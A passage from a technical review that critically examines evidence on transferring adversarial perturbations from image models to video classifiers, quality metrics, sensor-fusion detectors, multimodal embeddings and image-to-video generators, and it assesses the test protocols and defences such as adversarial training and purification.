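where J_x and J_u describe how the image and the points respond to changes in the object. A renderer, software that computes what each sensor would record, can supply both J_x and J_u. An image surrogate can stand in for ∇_xℓ, but nothing in an image model approximates ∇_uℓ. The attacker can choose Δs to make the first term large, and the second may then help, hurt or do nothing. The image surrogate in the earlier linear example had the same problem with motion.

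A bridge can thus carry a perturbation across to another sensor without giving the attacker any reason to expect damage there.

### Metrics that grade video quality

Video platforms use software called quality metrics to grade picture quality, for example when deciding how strongly to compress a film. These metrics take ordinary video, so the attacker needs no bridge, but they produce a score instead of a label. *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* (Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2025) attacks three of them using models that grade single photographs. It reuses the objective of the original image-to-video attack, applies it to CLIP's features too, and adds a term that keeps the perturbation similar from frame to frame.

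There was reason to expect poor results, because photo classifiers all have to recognise what a picture shows, while quality metrics respond to texture and noise and may weigh different details. *IOI* (2024) found low transfer even from one photo-quality metric to others with different architectures.

Gotin and colleagues altered ten short videos with budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 50. A video looks steadily worse as the budget grows, so a good metric should lower its score to match. The table shows how closely the scores followed a straight-line decline. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a lower value is supposed to mean a stronger attack. For the two attacks that used a surrogate, the table gives the best result from three photo-quality models.

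| Attack | Access to the target | VSFA | MDTVSFA | TiVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Queries | 0.635 | 0.617 | 0.570 |
| AttackVQA | Queries | 0.335 | 0.429 | 0.479 |
| PGD on a photo-quality model | None | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.480 |
| Photo-quality model with CLIP | None | 0.404 | 0.369 | 0.426 |

The image-based attack did better than AttackVQA on two of the three targets, without querying them. This is unreliable evidence for image surrogates because Gotin and colleagues use the absolute value of the correlation, which ignores its direction. Someone hiding defects would want a metric's scores to climb steadily as the video got worse. An attack that achieved this would produce a correlation of −1, with an absolute value of 1, the same as for an attack that had no effect.

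This also makes the ablation hard to interpret. Against VSFA, the photo-quality loss alone gave 0.849, and adding CLIP lowered it to 0.472. If 0.849 means that the attack mostly failed without CLIP, then CLIP caused most of the effect, and the photo-quality models were poor surrogates on their own despite being trained for a closely related task. The ablation doesn't include CLIP alone, so it can't show whether the photo-quality models contributed anything.

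In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Maximization and Targeting*, Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) fixed the problem of direction by trying to raise the score and reporting how far it rose. They also added two targets, DOVER and VMAF. Unlike the other targets, VMAF grades a video by comparing it with an original. The table includes four of their surrogates and, for comparison, Square Attack, which queries the target.

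| Surrogate | TiVQA | VSFA | DOVER | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAQ | +10.0% | +11.0% | −0.1% | +27.8% |
| DBCNN | −1.5% | +4.5% | −0.3% | +27.3% |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | +1.2% | +1.5% | +1.0% | +26.5% |
| NIMA | −0.5% | +0.9% | +1.4% | +26.3% |
| None (Square Attack) | +2.0% | +5.1% | −0.6% | +25.7% |

VMAF seems to be the easiest target, but its result is the least useful because the choice of surrogate can hardly be responsible for it. Ordinary PGD raised VMAF's score by 25.70% with each of three surrogates, and so did Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal on TiVQA and VSFA, where only SPAQ produced gains of about 10%. DOVER's score barely changed.

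Even the gains from SPAQ depended on information that a real attacker would lack. For each pair of surrogate and target, Gotin and colleagues tried 18 combinations of budget and number of passes, then reported the one that raised the target's score most. On VSFA, the best gain was 11.0% with five passes but only 1.5% with ten. They conclude that an attacker has to test the settings separately for each target, which undermines the idea of an attack without queries.

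They also offer better evidence that the features are similar than the cosine similarities in the original image-to-video study. They learned a linear map from the image models' features to the video models' features on 10% of the frames and tested it on the rest. Correlations reached 88% for some pairs of layers. Learning a map avoids the problem of arbitrary channel order. But they split the data by frame, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test may have been easy.

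The gains on TiVQA and VSFA support the modest version of the claim, but the result on DOVER is a reason not to extend it to quality metrics in general.

### Cameras combined with laser scanners

Many driving systems combine cameras with a laser scanner, or LiDAR, which measures distances and returns a 3D point cloud. An image model can't process this point cloud, but it can process all the inputs to the camera-only detectors that build overhead maps.

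*Multi-view Correlation based Black-box Adversarial Attack for 3D Object Detection* (2021) comes closest to testing the literal claim. Its surrogate is an image segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or car. A second network uses this surrogate to learn how to alter camera images, and a projection transfers the alterations to the point cloud. The paper reports that the attack was effective on the KITTI driving dataset.

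The attack relies heavily on projecting image changes onto the laser points. Geometry can match an altered pixel to the points behind it, but the attack also needs a rule for converting a change in the pixel's colour into a change in the points' positions. That rule may matter more to the laser half of the target than the segmentation network does. One way to separate their effects would be to move the same points by the same distances in random directions. If this did as much harm, the image model would be responsible only for the damage done through the camera.

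An attack may also succeed without altering the laser data. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six combined detectors and one camera-only detector with patches that affected only the camera images. They report that mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. When they aimed to hide a particular object, its detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

Whether this works depends on how much the detector relies on its cameras. Suppose a detector reports a car when the weighted average of its camera and laser evidence exceeds 0.5, and both start at 0.8. An attack cuts the camera evidence to 0.1. With equal weights, the average falls to 0.45 and the detector misses the car. If the camera's weight is only 0.3, the average is 0.59 and the detector still reports the car.

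Cheng and colleagues tailored their attack to each combined detector, so their results are only indirect evidence for the claim about surrogates. The results do suggest that an image surrogate could be useful against some of these systems without any bridge. An image surrogate would not help against a detector that had only a laser scanner.

An attack can also reach both sensors through a single physical object. Xingxing Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, describe two earlier attacks that put an adversarial object on a car's roof in simulation and render it for both the camera and the laser scanner. Both attacks adjust the object's shape and surface texture. A laser scanner mainly measures distance, so shape affects both sensors, while paint affects mostly the camera. In the SABER tests, however,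 colours did nearly all the damage and shape very little. If that holds more widely, image surrogates are best at exploiting colour, which a laser scanner mostly misses.

### One patch for visible and infrared cameras

An infrared camera produces a grid of pixels, so an image model can process its output and supply gradients for it. Someone who could edit the infrared files could use those gradients to change the pixels directly. A physical attacker would also need a way to turn the pixel changes into changes in heat, because heat is what the camera records. A printed pattern that confuses an ordinary camera may not show up in infrared at all.

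Xingxing Wei and colleagues used the outline of a patch as their bridge. They cut the patch from aerogel, a white insulating material, and attached it to a person's clothing. An ordinary camera records a white shape, and an infrared camera records a shape of a different temperature from its surroundings. The attack succeeds only if the pedestrian goes undetected in both images:

$$\max\left(f_{\text{vis}}(x_{\text{vis}}),\ f_{\text{inf}}(x_{\text{inf}})\right) < \text{threshold}$$

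Here each f is a detector's confidence that it has found a pedestrian. The search starts from a set of circular patches and repeatedly alters and recombines their outlines, keeping the outlines that lower the two confidence scores most. Its success rate was over 80%.

This attack succeeds across two types of sensor, but it uses no surrogate. It learns which outlines work only by querying the two target detectors. Xingxing Wei and colleagues also found that the two scores usually fell at different rates during the search, so a patch might fool one detector and not the other, and they had to add a procedure to balance the scores. This counts slightly against using a visible-light model as a surrogate for an infrared one, since progress against the first detector did not guarantee progress against the second.

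### Shared embedding spaces

Some models, such as ImageBind, convert pictures, sounds and text into points in one shared embedding space, where a photo of a tiger, a recording of a tiger and the word "tiger" should all lie close together. Such a space seems to provide a ready link between images and other kinds of data.

Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, tested an attack called CrossFire on systems that use ImageBind to generate pictures and text. The attacker picks a phrase, such as "A huge tiger", and wants the system to produce a tiger whatever image it receives. CrossFire first uses an image generator to turn the phrase into a picture, t. It then alters the input image v so that its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the picture's:

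$$\min_{\delta}\ \left\|\hat f(t) - \hat f(v+\delta)\right\|_2^2$$

where f̂ is the embedding, rescaled to remove differences in length. An earlier attack matched the altered image to the embedding of the phrase itself, relying on the shared space to connect the two.

On ImageNet photographs with ε = 16, CrossFire succeeded 98% of the time and the earlier attack 51%, although both came close to their targets in the shared space, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.93. Matching a picture of a tiger evidently worked better than matching the words "A huge tiger". Before any alteration, the photographs scored 0.42 against the tiger picture and only 0.03 against the phrase, so images and text seem to occupy different parts of the space. This gap would weaken the shared space as a link between text and images, even when the attacker has full access to the model that produces it.

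For sound, the attack turns the phrase into a recording and alters another recording to match it. The gradients have to pass through an encoder that accepts audio. An image encoder could provide a target point in the shared space, but it couldn't provide the gradients for changing the sound wave to reach it.

In their main tests, Dou and colleagues also assume the shared-encoder case, in which the attacker has the target's own encoder. They report that the attack still succeeds at a high rate when the encoders differ. That would show transfer between encoders that accept the same kind of input, but it would not show whether an image surrogate works against a system that takes only sound.

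### Photographs that resist animation

Image-to-video generators animate a single photograph, usually with a written prompt, and people can use them to make fake videos of someone without consent. Several research groups are trying to prevent this by adding a small perturbation to a photo before its owner shares it. This is an adversarial attack in which the owner is the attacker and the goal is to ruin the generated video. The input is one image, so the perturbation doesn't need to be extended across frames or views.

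Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by an encoded version of the photo. Still-image generators often work the same way, and researchers had already developed perturbations to disrupt them. One could test the claim directly by crafting a perturbation on a still-image generator and checking whether it also ruins a video generator's output.

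*LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with three protections designed for image generators, which at first looks like this test. The table shows a face-recognition model's scores for how closely the face in the generated video matched the face in the photo. Lower scores mean better protection. All methods had a budget of ε = 16.

| Protection | Designed for | Wan2.1 | CogVideoX |
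|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| PhotoGuard | Image generators | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| SDS+ | Image generators | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| AdvDM | Image generators | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| I2VGuard | Video generators | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Anti-Prompt | Video generators | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| LETHE | Video generators | 0.43 | 0.30 |

On CogVideoX, all three older methods did better than I2VGuard, which was designed for video. But the results are labelled white-box, which suggests the researchers applied every method to the video generator itself. If so, the table compares objectives from work on image generators but doesn't test an image model as the surrogate.

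Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) are clearer about this in *Anti-I2V*. Their comparison also includes methods from image generation, but they crafted every perturbation in the transfer tests on CogVideoX, a video generator. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) also include PhotoGuard among their baselines in *PhaseBreak*, but their own method requires white-box access to a video generator. None of these comparisons clearly tests an image surrogate.

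LETHE's own method suggests what an image surrogate might lack. In a generator such as Wan2.1, each later frame takes the person's appearance from the photo through attention. Part m of a later frame receives

$$o_m = \sum_i \alpha_{mi}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{mi}\ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_{mi} = 1$$

where the vectors vᵢ hold the appearance of different parts of the photo. The result is always a blend of these vectors. If they were all the same, the part of the frame showing the face and the part showing the wall would receive identical information. Boheng Li and colleagues tested this by moving the vectors towards a common centre inside the model. A shift of 20% of the distance caused visible flaws in the face, and at 30% the person was no longer recognisable. Their perturbation tries to produce the same effect from outside, while also drawing more of the later frames' attention to the damaged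 vectors.

A still-image generator produces no later frames, so an attacker couldn't use one to optimise that second effect. A perturbation made with one might still damage the encoded photo enough to ruin the video.

LETHE's perturbations also protect against video generators they were not crafted on, but less strongly. Perturbations crafted on Wan2.1 cut that model's face-match score by 48%. On two other generators with the same architecture, they lowered all the measures by about 40%. On Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video, which differ more from Wan2.1, they cut the face-match score by about 30%.

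Vu and colleagues found a larger contrast. Their transfer tests compare perturbations crafted on CogVideoX with two other generators as targets. The table sets these results beside those for perturbations crafted directly on each target, for their own method and for MIST, which comes from image generation. (The transfer tests appear to use a subset of the faces in the direct tests, so the comparison is approximate.)

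| Method and target | Face match: clean | Direct | Transferred | Video quality: clean | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-I2V, Open-Sora | 0.598 | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.782 | 0.554 | 0.588 |
| MIST, Open-Sora | 0.598 | 0.493 | 0.547 | 0.782 | 0.594 | 0.636 |
| Anti-I2V, DynamiCrafter | 0.528 | 0.151 | 0.294 | 0.794 | 0.047 | 0.491 |
| MIST, DynamiCrafter | 0.528 | 0.262 | 0.289 | 0.794 | 0.269 | 0.518 |

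Anti-I2V lost almost none of its effect when it moved from CogVideoX to Open-Sora, which is also a transformer. Its effect shrank considerably on DynamiCrafter, which uses an older U-Net design. The attack crafted directly on DynamiCrafter left almost no video quality, while the transferred one left more than half. After transfer, Anti-I2V was also no better than MIST at hiding the person's identity, although it had been far better when crafted directly. The specialised objective apparently helped mainly when the owner had the model being attacked.

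DynamiCrafter, a U-Net video generator, would be an interesting target for an image surrogate. Boheng Li and colleagues note that U-Net video generators largely inherit their components from image generators. DynamiCrafter might therefore resemble a still-image generator more closely than it resembles CogVideoX, another video generator. A successful attack would then be close to the case where the surrogate and target share an encoder, and Wan2.1 or Open-Sora would be a harder test.

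A shared design doesn't make transfer predictable either. PhaseBreak tries to disturb the order of movements in the video, and measures success partly by how abruptly the motion changes speed. Both its targets, Stable Video Diffusion and DynamiCrafter, are U-Nets. On DynamiCrafter, perturbations crafted on Stable Video Diffusion raised this measure by 29%, compared with 635% for perturbations crafted on DynamiCrafter itself. On Stable Video Diffusion, perturbations crafted on DynamiCrafter raised it by 144%, compared with only 59% for those crafted on Stable Video Diffusion itself.

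That reversal is surprising. Zhang and colleagues' direct attack on Stable Video Diffusion may have been far from the strongest possible, or the measure may pick up flickering and other flaws that their objective doesn't target. On their measure of inconsistent motion direction, the direct attack had the larger effect, as expected. It raised the measure by 461% on Stable Video Diffusion, compared with 237% for the transferred perturbations.

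## How scoring, sample size and defences change the results

A published success rate depends on the test setup as well as on how good the attack is. The table compares three of the tests described earlier.

| Test | Budget (ε) | Score | Clips | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 16 | Correct answers overturned | 101 or 400, all of which every target had classified correctly | Settings tuned on the target models |
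| Naseer and colleagues | 16 | Accuracy remaining | About 1,500 per dataset, including clips the target gets wrong | The target's training data |
| Hui Lu and colleagues, on LLaVA-NeXT | 8 | Correct answers overturned | 100 per task | The target's image encoder |

Readers can convert remaining accuracy into an approximate success rate if they know the target's clean accuracy. The other differences are harder to correct for. For example, halving the budget cut Li and colleagues' success rate by more than half, but the drop might be larger or smaller for another attack.

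The choice of clips also affects the success rate. Wei uses only clips that every target classifies correctly. This is fair to the targets, but it favours clips that are easy to recognise and so probably harder to attack. Suppose a target classifies 100 clips correctly, 60 of them easily and 40 only narrowly. An attack that succeeds on half of the easy clips and 90% of the others has a success rate of 66%. If the 40 borderline clips are excluded because another model misclassified them, the attack's success rate falls to 50%.

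The same attack with the same budget can have very different success rates in different papers. Two 2026 papers tested OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed copies of a photograph, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and the same software library. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports that OPS fooled a vision transformer 90.6% of the time, while *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports 65.0%. The second paper used only images that every system had classified correctly, and its models may have had different weights.

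### How far chance can move a result

Wei's UCF-101 results rest on only 101 clips, one per class. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the attack fooled the larger non-local network on 72 of them, or 71.3%. For an observed rate p and n clips, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.713\times 0.287}{101}} \approx 0.088$$

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 80%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many clips. The margin is just under 5 points for 400 clips and about 2.5 for Naseer's 1,500. The formula covers only the chance variation in which clips the researchers drew, and retraining the target would add more variation.

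Averaging over six targets gives 606 outcomes, but it reduces the margin of error less than testing 606 separate clips would. The outcomes come from the same 101 clips, and a clip that is easy to attack on one target is probably easy on the others. The margin of error for Wei's UCF-101 average is somewhere between 4 points, if all 606 outcomes were independent, and 9 points, if every target failed on the same clips.

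When two attacks are tested on the same clips, the strength of the comparison depends on how often they disagree, meaning that one fools the target and the other doesn't. Against the larger Temporal Pyramid Network, ResNet-101 alone fooled the target on 62 clips and the four-model ensemble on 53. If the 53 were all among the 62, the attacks disagreed on nine clips, and only ResNet-101 succeeded on those nine. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If they instead disagreed on 31 clips, 20 favouring ResNet-101 and 11 favouring the ensemble, chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 15% of the time. The published totals fit both cases, so they can't show whether adding models really hurt the attack on this target.

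### Points lost and answers lost

On Something-Something-V2, Naseer's strongest attack from DINO cut TimeSformer's accuracy from 45.1% to 15.8%, a fall of 29.3 points, or 65% of its correct answers. On UCF-101, the same attack cut accuracy from 90.6% to 45.2%, which is a larger fall in points (45.4) but a smaller share of the correct answers (50%).

The two measures therefore rank the datasets in opposite orders. Someone running a video site may care most about points, which show how many more clips will get the wrong label. The share better measures how reliably an attack overturns a correct answer, which is usually what matters when comparing surrogates.

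The 65% is also a minimum, because an attack occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. If that happened on 2% of all clips, the model answered correctly both before and after the attack on only 13.8% of all clips, so the attack overturned 69% of the originally correct answers.

### Which gains survived a common benchmark

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks on photo classifiers and tests them on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same perturbation budget (ε = 16) and the same number of steps (10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones). Most of the attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The test models are eight ordinary classifiers, including the surrogate, and five defences.

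Adding momentum still helped, raising the average success rate of the basic many-step attack from 27.7% to 38.3%. VMI-FGSM, which also adjusts each gradient using gradients at nearby points, reached 52.7%, but ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it did worse. Similarly, among attacks that transform the image, seven of the 15 listed after DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies, scored below DEM's 68.1%.

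The paper attributes this to unfair comparisons. Some researchers left out strong earlier attacks, and others compared an image-transforming attack only with gradient-based ones, which tend to be weaker. Video studies have similar problems with baselines, as the conflicting figures for Temporal Translation showed.

Some newer attacks have made large gains. MEF, which looks for perturbations that keep working when slightly altered, averaged 77.5%, and OPS averaged 91.2%. Part of these gains may come from extra computation, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients an attack computes at each step.

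The benchmark's scores may also overstate how well attacks work, because its formula counts every wrong answer as a success, apparently including photographs the model would have got wrong anyway. On the classifier defended by adversarial training, even the weakest attacks score about 40%, while almost all the targeted attacks score close to zero. This is probably because the classifier misclassifies roughly 40% of the photographs without any attack.

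The paper recommends saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because such files can't store the fractional pixel values that an attack computes. For video, the equivalent would be to encode and then decode the clip, which usually discards some detail.

### Targeted attacks and smaller budgets

On a model with 400 labels, an untargeted attack can succeed in 399 ways and a targeted attack in only one. In terms of the loss L, the attacker solves one of two problems:

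$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{x'} L(f(x'), y^*)$$

where f is the surrogate, y the correct label and y* the label the attacker wants. Wei's objective doesn't fit the second problem, because it pushes a frame's features away from where they started without specifying where they should go.

Wei and Naseer tested only untargeted attacks, and a limited search found no results for targeted image-to-video attacks on action recognition. The closest evidence is a targeted CLIP-based attack by Xu and colleagues, but it was against photo classifiers and used twice the usual perturbation budget.

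The benchmark suggests that the change would sharply reduce success rates. BFA and ILPD, two attacks that disrupt a surrogate's intermediate features much as Wei's does, averaged 71.6% and 63.3% when untargeted, but 4.3% and 1.6% when targeted. CFM, a feature-based attack designed for targeted use, averaged 37.7%, so features can still be useful in targeted attacks. The highest targeted average was 56.6%, for L2T, which searches for the best combination of image transformations. The paper nevertheless describes Everywhere Attack, at 41.3%, as the state of the art.

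*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) varied both the attack goal and the budget. The table shows the average success of three attacks crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on three other photo classifiers, using 500 images.

| Goal and budget | Plain PGD | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 16 | 6.2% | 49.4% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, ε = 4 | 2.8% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
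| Targeted, ε = 16 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, ε = 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS still fooled the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every row, so the attack hadn't failed. The paper concludes that the usual protocol, untargeted with ε = 16, can overstate transfer. It argues that a perturbation that large may confuse any model simply by damaging the image, without exploiting a weakness the models share.

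The table alone doesn't establish that general damage is the main cause, since a smaller budget also weakens a genuine transfer attack. Plain PGD had the same budget of 16 but hardly fooled the other models, which is evidence against that explanation. PGD's total change may have been smaller, though, so the random-noise control missing from the video tests would be useful here too.

The choice of surrogate made an even larger difference. Plain PGD averaged 78.5% when crafted on an adversarially trained Swin transformer, compared with 6.2% on the ordinary ResNet-50. Wei and Naseer used no adversarially trained surrogates, so their results may understate how well some image models work as surrogates. But nearly all the success rates for image-to-video attacks come from untargeted tests with ε = 16, and nobody has shown how much of that success would remain at ε = 4.

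### Adversarial training

Wei and Naseer also attacked undefended models. The same limited search found no test of the defences below against an image-to-video attack, so the evidence on them comes from photographs or from attacks crafted on video models.

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns and training it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

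Adversarial training solves two nested problems. The inner one finds a damaging perturbation δ for each example, and the outer one adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the harm. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. This is a heavy load for video models, which already take a lot of computation to train. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *VideoPure* that the method lowers accuracy on clean inputs and protects poorly against kinds of attack not used in training. Work on video versions continues, including *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) and *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025).

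On photographs, adversarial training is effective against attacks crafted on normally trained surrogates. In the July 2026 study, seven attacks crafted on a normal ResNet-50 with ε = 4 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at most 2.2% of the time, even though the two models share an architecture. Plain PGD did somewhat better when the surrogate and target were both adversarially trained, with an average success rate of 5.8% across pairs of different architectures.

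In the benchmark, OPS had a 60.9% success rate against the adversarially trained classifier at ε = 16. If about 40 points of that are errors the classifier makes without an attack, OPS added about 20. Adversarial training therefore seems to have held up much better than DiffPure, which cleans the image first. OPS succeeded against DiffPure 88.9% of the time.

### Purification and compression

Purification cleans the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. Diffusion-based methods add noise to the clip, then use a generative model to remove it and try to remove the perturbation too. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the scene. VideoPure, by Jiang and colleagues, processes the whole clip to keep neighbouring frames consistent, then classifies several partly cleaned versions and takes a vote.

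JPEG compression is a way to clean each frame that takes less computation. It splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 20. A perturbation that raises a pattern's strength from 41 to 46 vanishes, because both round to 40. One that raises it from 41 to 51 grows from 10 to 20, because 51 rounds to 60.

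Jiang and colleagues compared these defences with temporal shuffling, which puts the frames in random order. They crafted the attacks on the undefended target itself, a non-local network, with ε = 4. The table gives the target's accuracy on about 100 clips from each dataset.

| Defence | UCF-101: clean | PGD | Temporal Translation | Kinetics-400: clean | PGD | Temporal Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
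| None | 100% | 8.9% | 11.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| JPEG | 99% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 97% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Temporal shuffling | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 96% | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 98% | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 91% | 90.0% | 61.0% |

Shuffling the frames stopped PGD but did nothing against Temporal Translation, probably because PGD fits its perturbation to one frame order, while Temporal Translation is designed not to depend on precise timing. An image-to-video attack that perturbs each frame separately doesn't depend on frame order either, so shuffling would probably be a poor defence against it.

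Both diffusion methods were also less effective against Temporal Translation than against PGD. Perturbations designed to transfer may survive cleaning better. If so, tests with PGD overstate how well these defences work against transfer attacks.

JPEG compression gave the video models almost no protection. It was much more effective in the July 2026 study, where ordinary PGD with the same budget fooled a photo classifier behind JPEG only 19.4% of the time. About half of those errors came from the compression itself, because the classifier got 10.6% of the compressed photographs wrong without any attack. That study used a severe quality setting of 20, while the JPEG defence in the video tests barely affected clean accuracy, which suggests milder compression.

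A defence can also look strong because the attack used to test it is flawed. Jiang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, which are designed to get round a known defence. On UCF-101, VideoPure's accuracy rose from 94.1% under ordinary PGD to 100% under one such attack, which is higher than its accuracy on clean clips. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so the 100% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack computes gradients as if purification left the clip roughly unchanged, and the July 2026 study found that assumption unsuitable for diffusion-based purifiers of still images.

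Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, replace many of a clip's pixel values with random noise and train a network to fill them in. With ε = 8, a version trained on PGD examples restored the correct label for 87.5% of the clips that PGD had fooled, averaged over UCF-101 and HMDB. A version trained without any attack examples restored 83.5%. Under a stronger adaptive attack, the figures fell to 22.0% and 32.0%. The general version is more relevant to image surrogates, since a defender can't know which attack to train on. (Tang and colleagues define their score as the share of fooled clips restored, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies in the table.)

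Keeping the purifier secret may not help much. In the July 2026 study, an attack with ε = 4 crafted through one public purifier succeeded 58% to 96% of the time against eight others, including JPEG. But the attacker also had the target's own classifier, so this is close to the shared-encoder case. An attacker with only a photo classifier would have to get past both an unknown purifier and an unknown video model.

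### Checks for consistency over time

A defence for video can check whether frames are consistent with one another, which is impossible with a single photograph. Objects usually move smoothly, so software can estimate the motion between two frames and use it to predict the next one. If the model's output for the real frame differs sharply from its output for the predicted frame, someone may have tampered with the clip. AdvIT, a detector cited in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, uses temporal consistency to look for adversarial frames.

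How well such checks catch image-to-video attacks isn't established. Wei's attack should be relatively easy to catch, because it perturbs each frame separately without making the perturbations follow the moving objects. Kim and colleagues' flickering universal perturbation might also be relatively easy to catch for the same reason. Linhao Huang and colleagues' attack copies each perturbation across three or four frames, so it would leave fewer abrupt changes to detect.

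Tang and colleagues' network can also detect attacks by measuring how strongly it would alter a clip. A random attacked clip scores higher than a random clean one 98% of the time for PGD, but only 79% of the time for an attack designed to make the smallest possible change. A consistency check would probably have similar trouble with faint perturbations. It would also have to tolerate cuts, camera flashes and objects coming into view, so making it more sensitive would cause more false alarms on ordinary clips.
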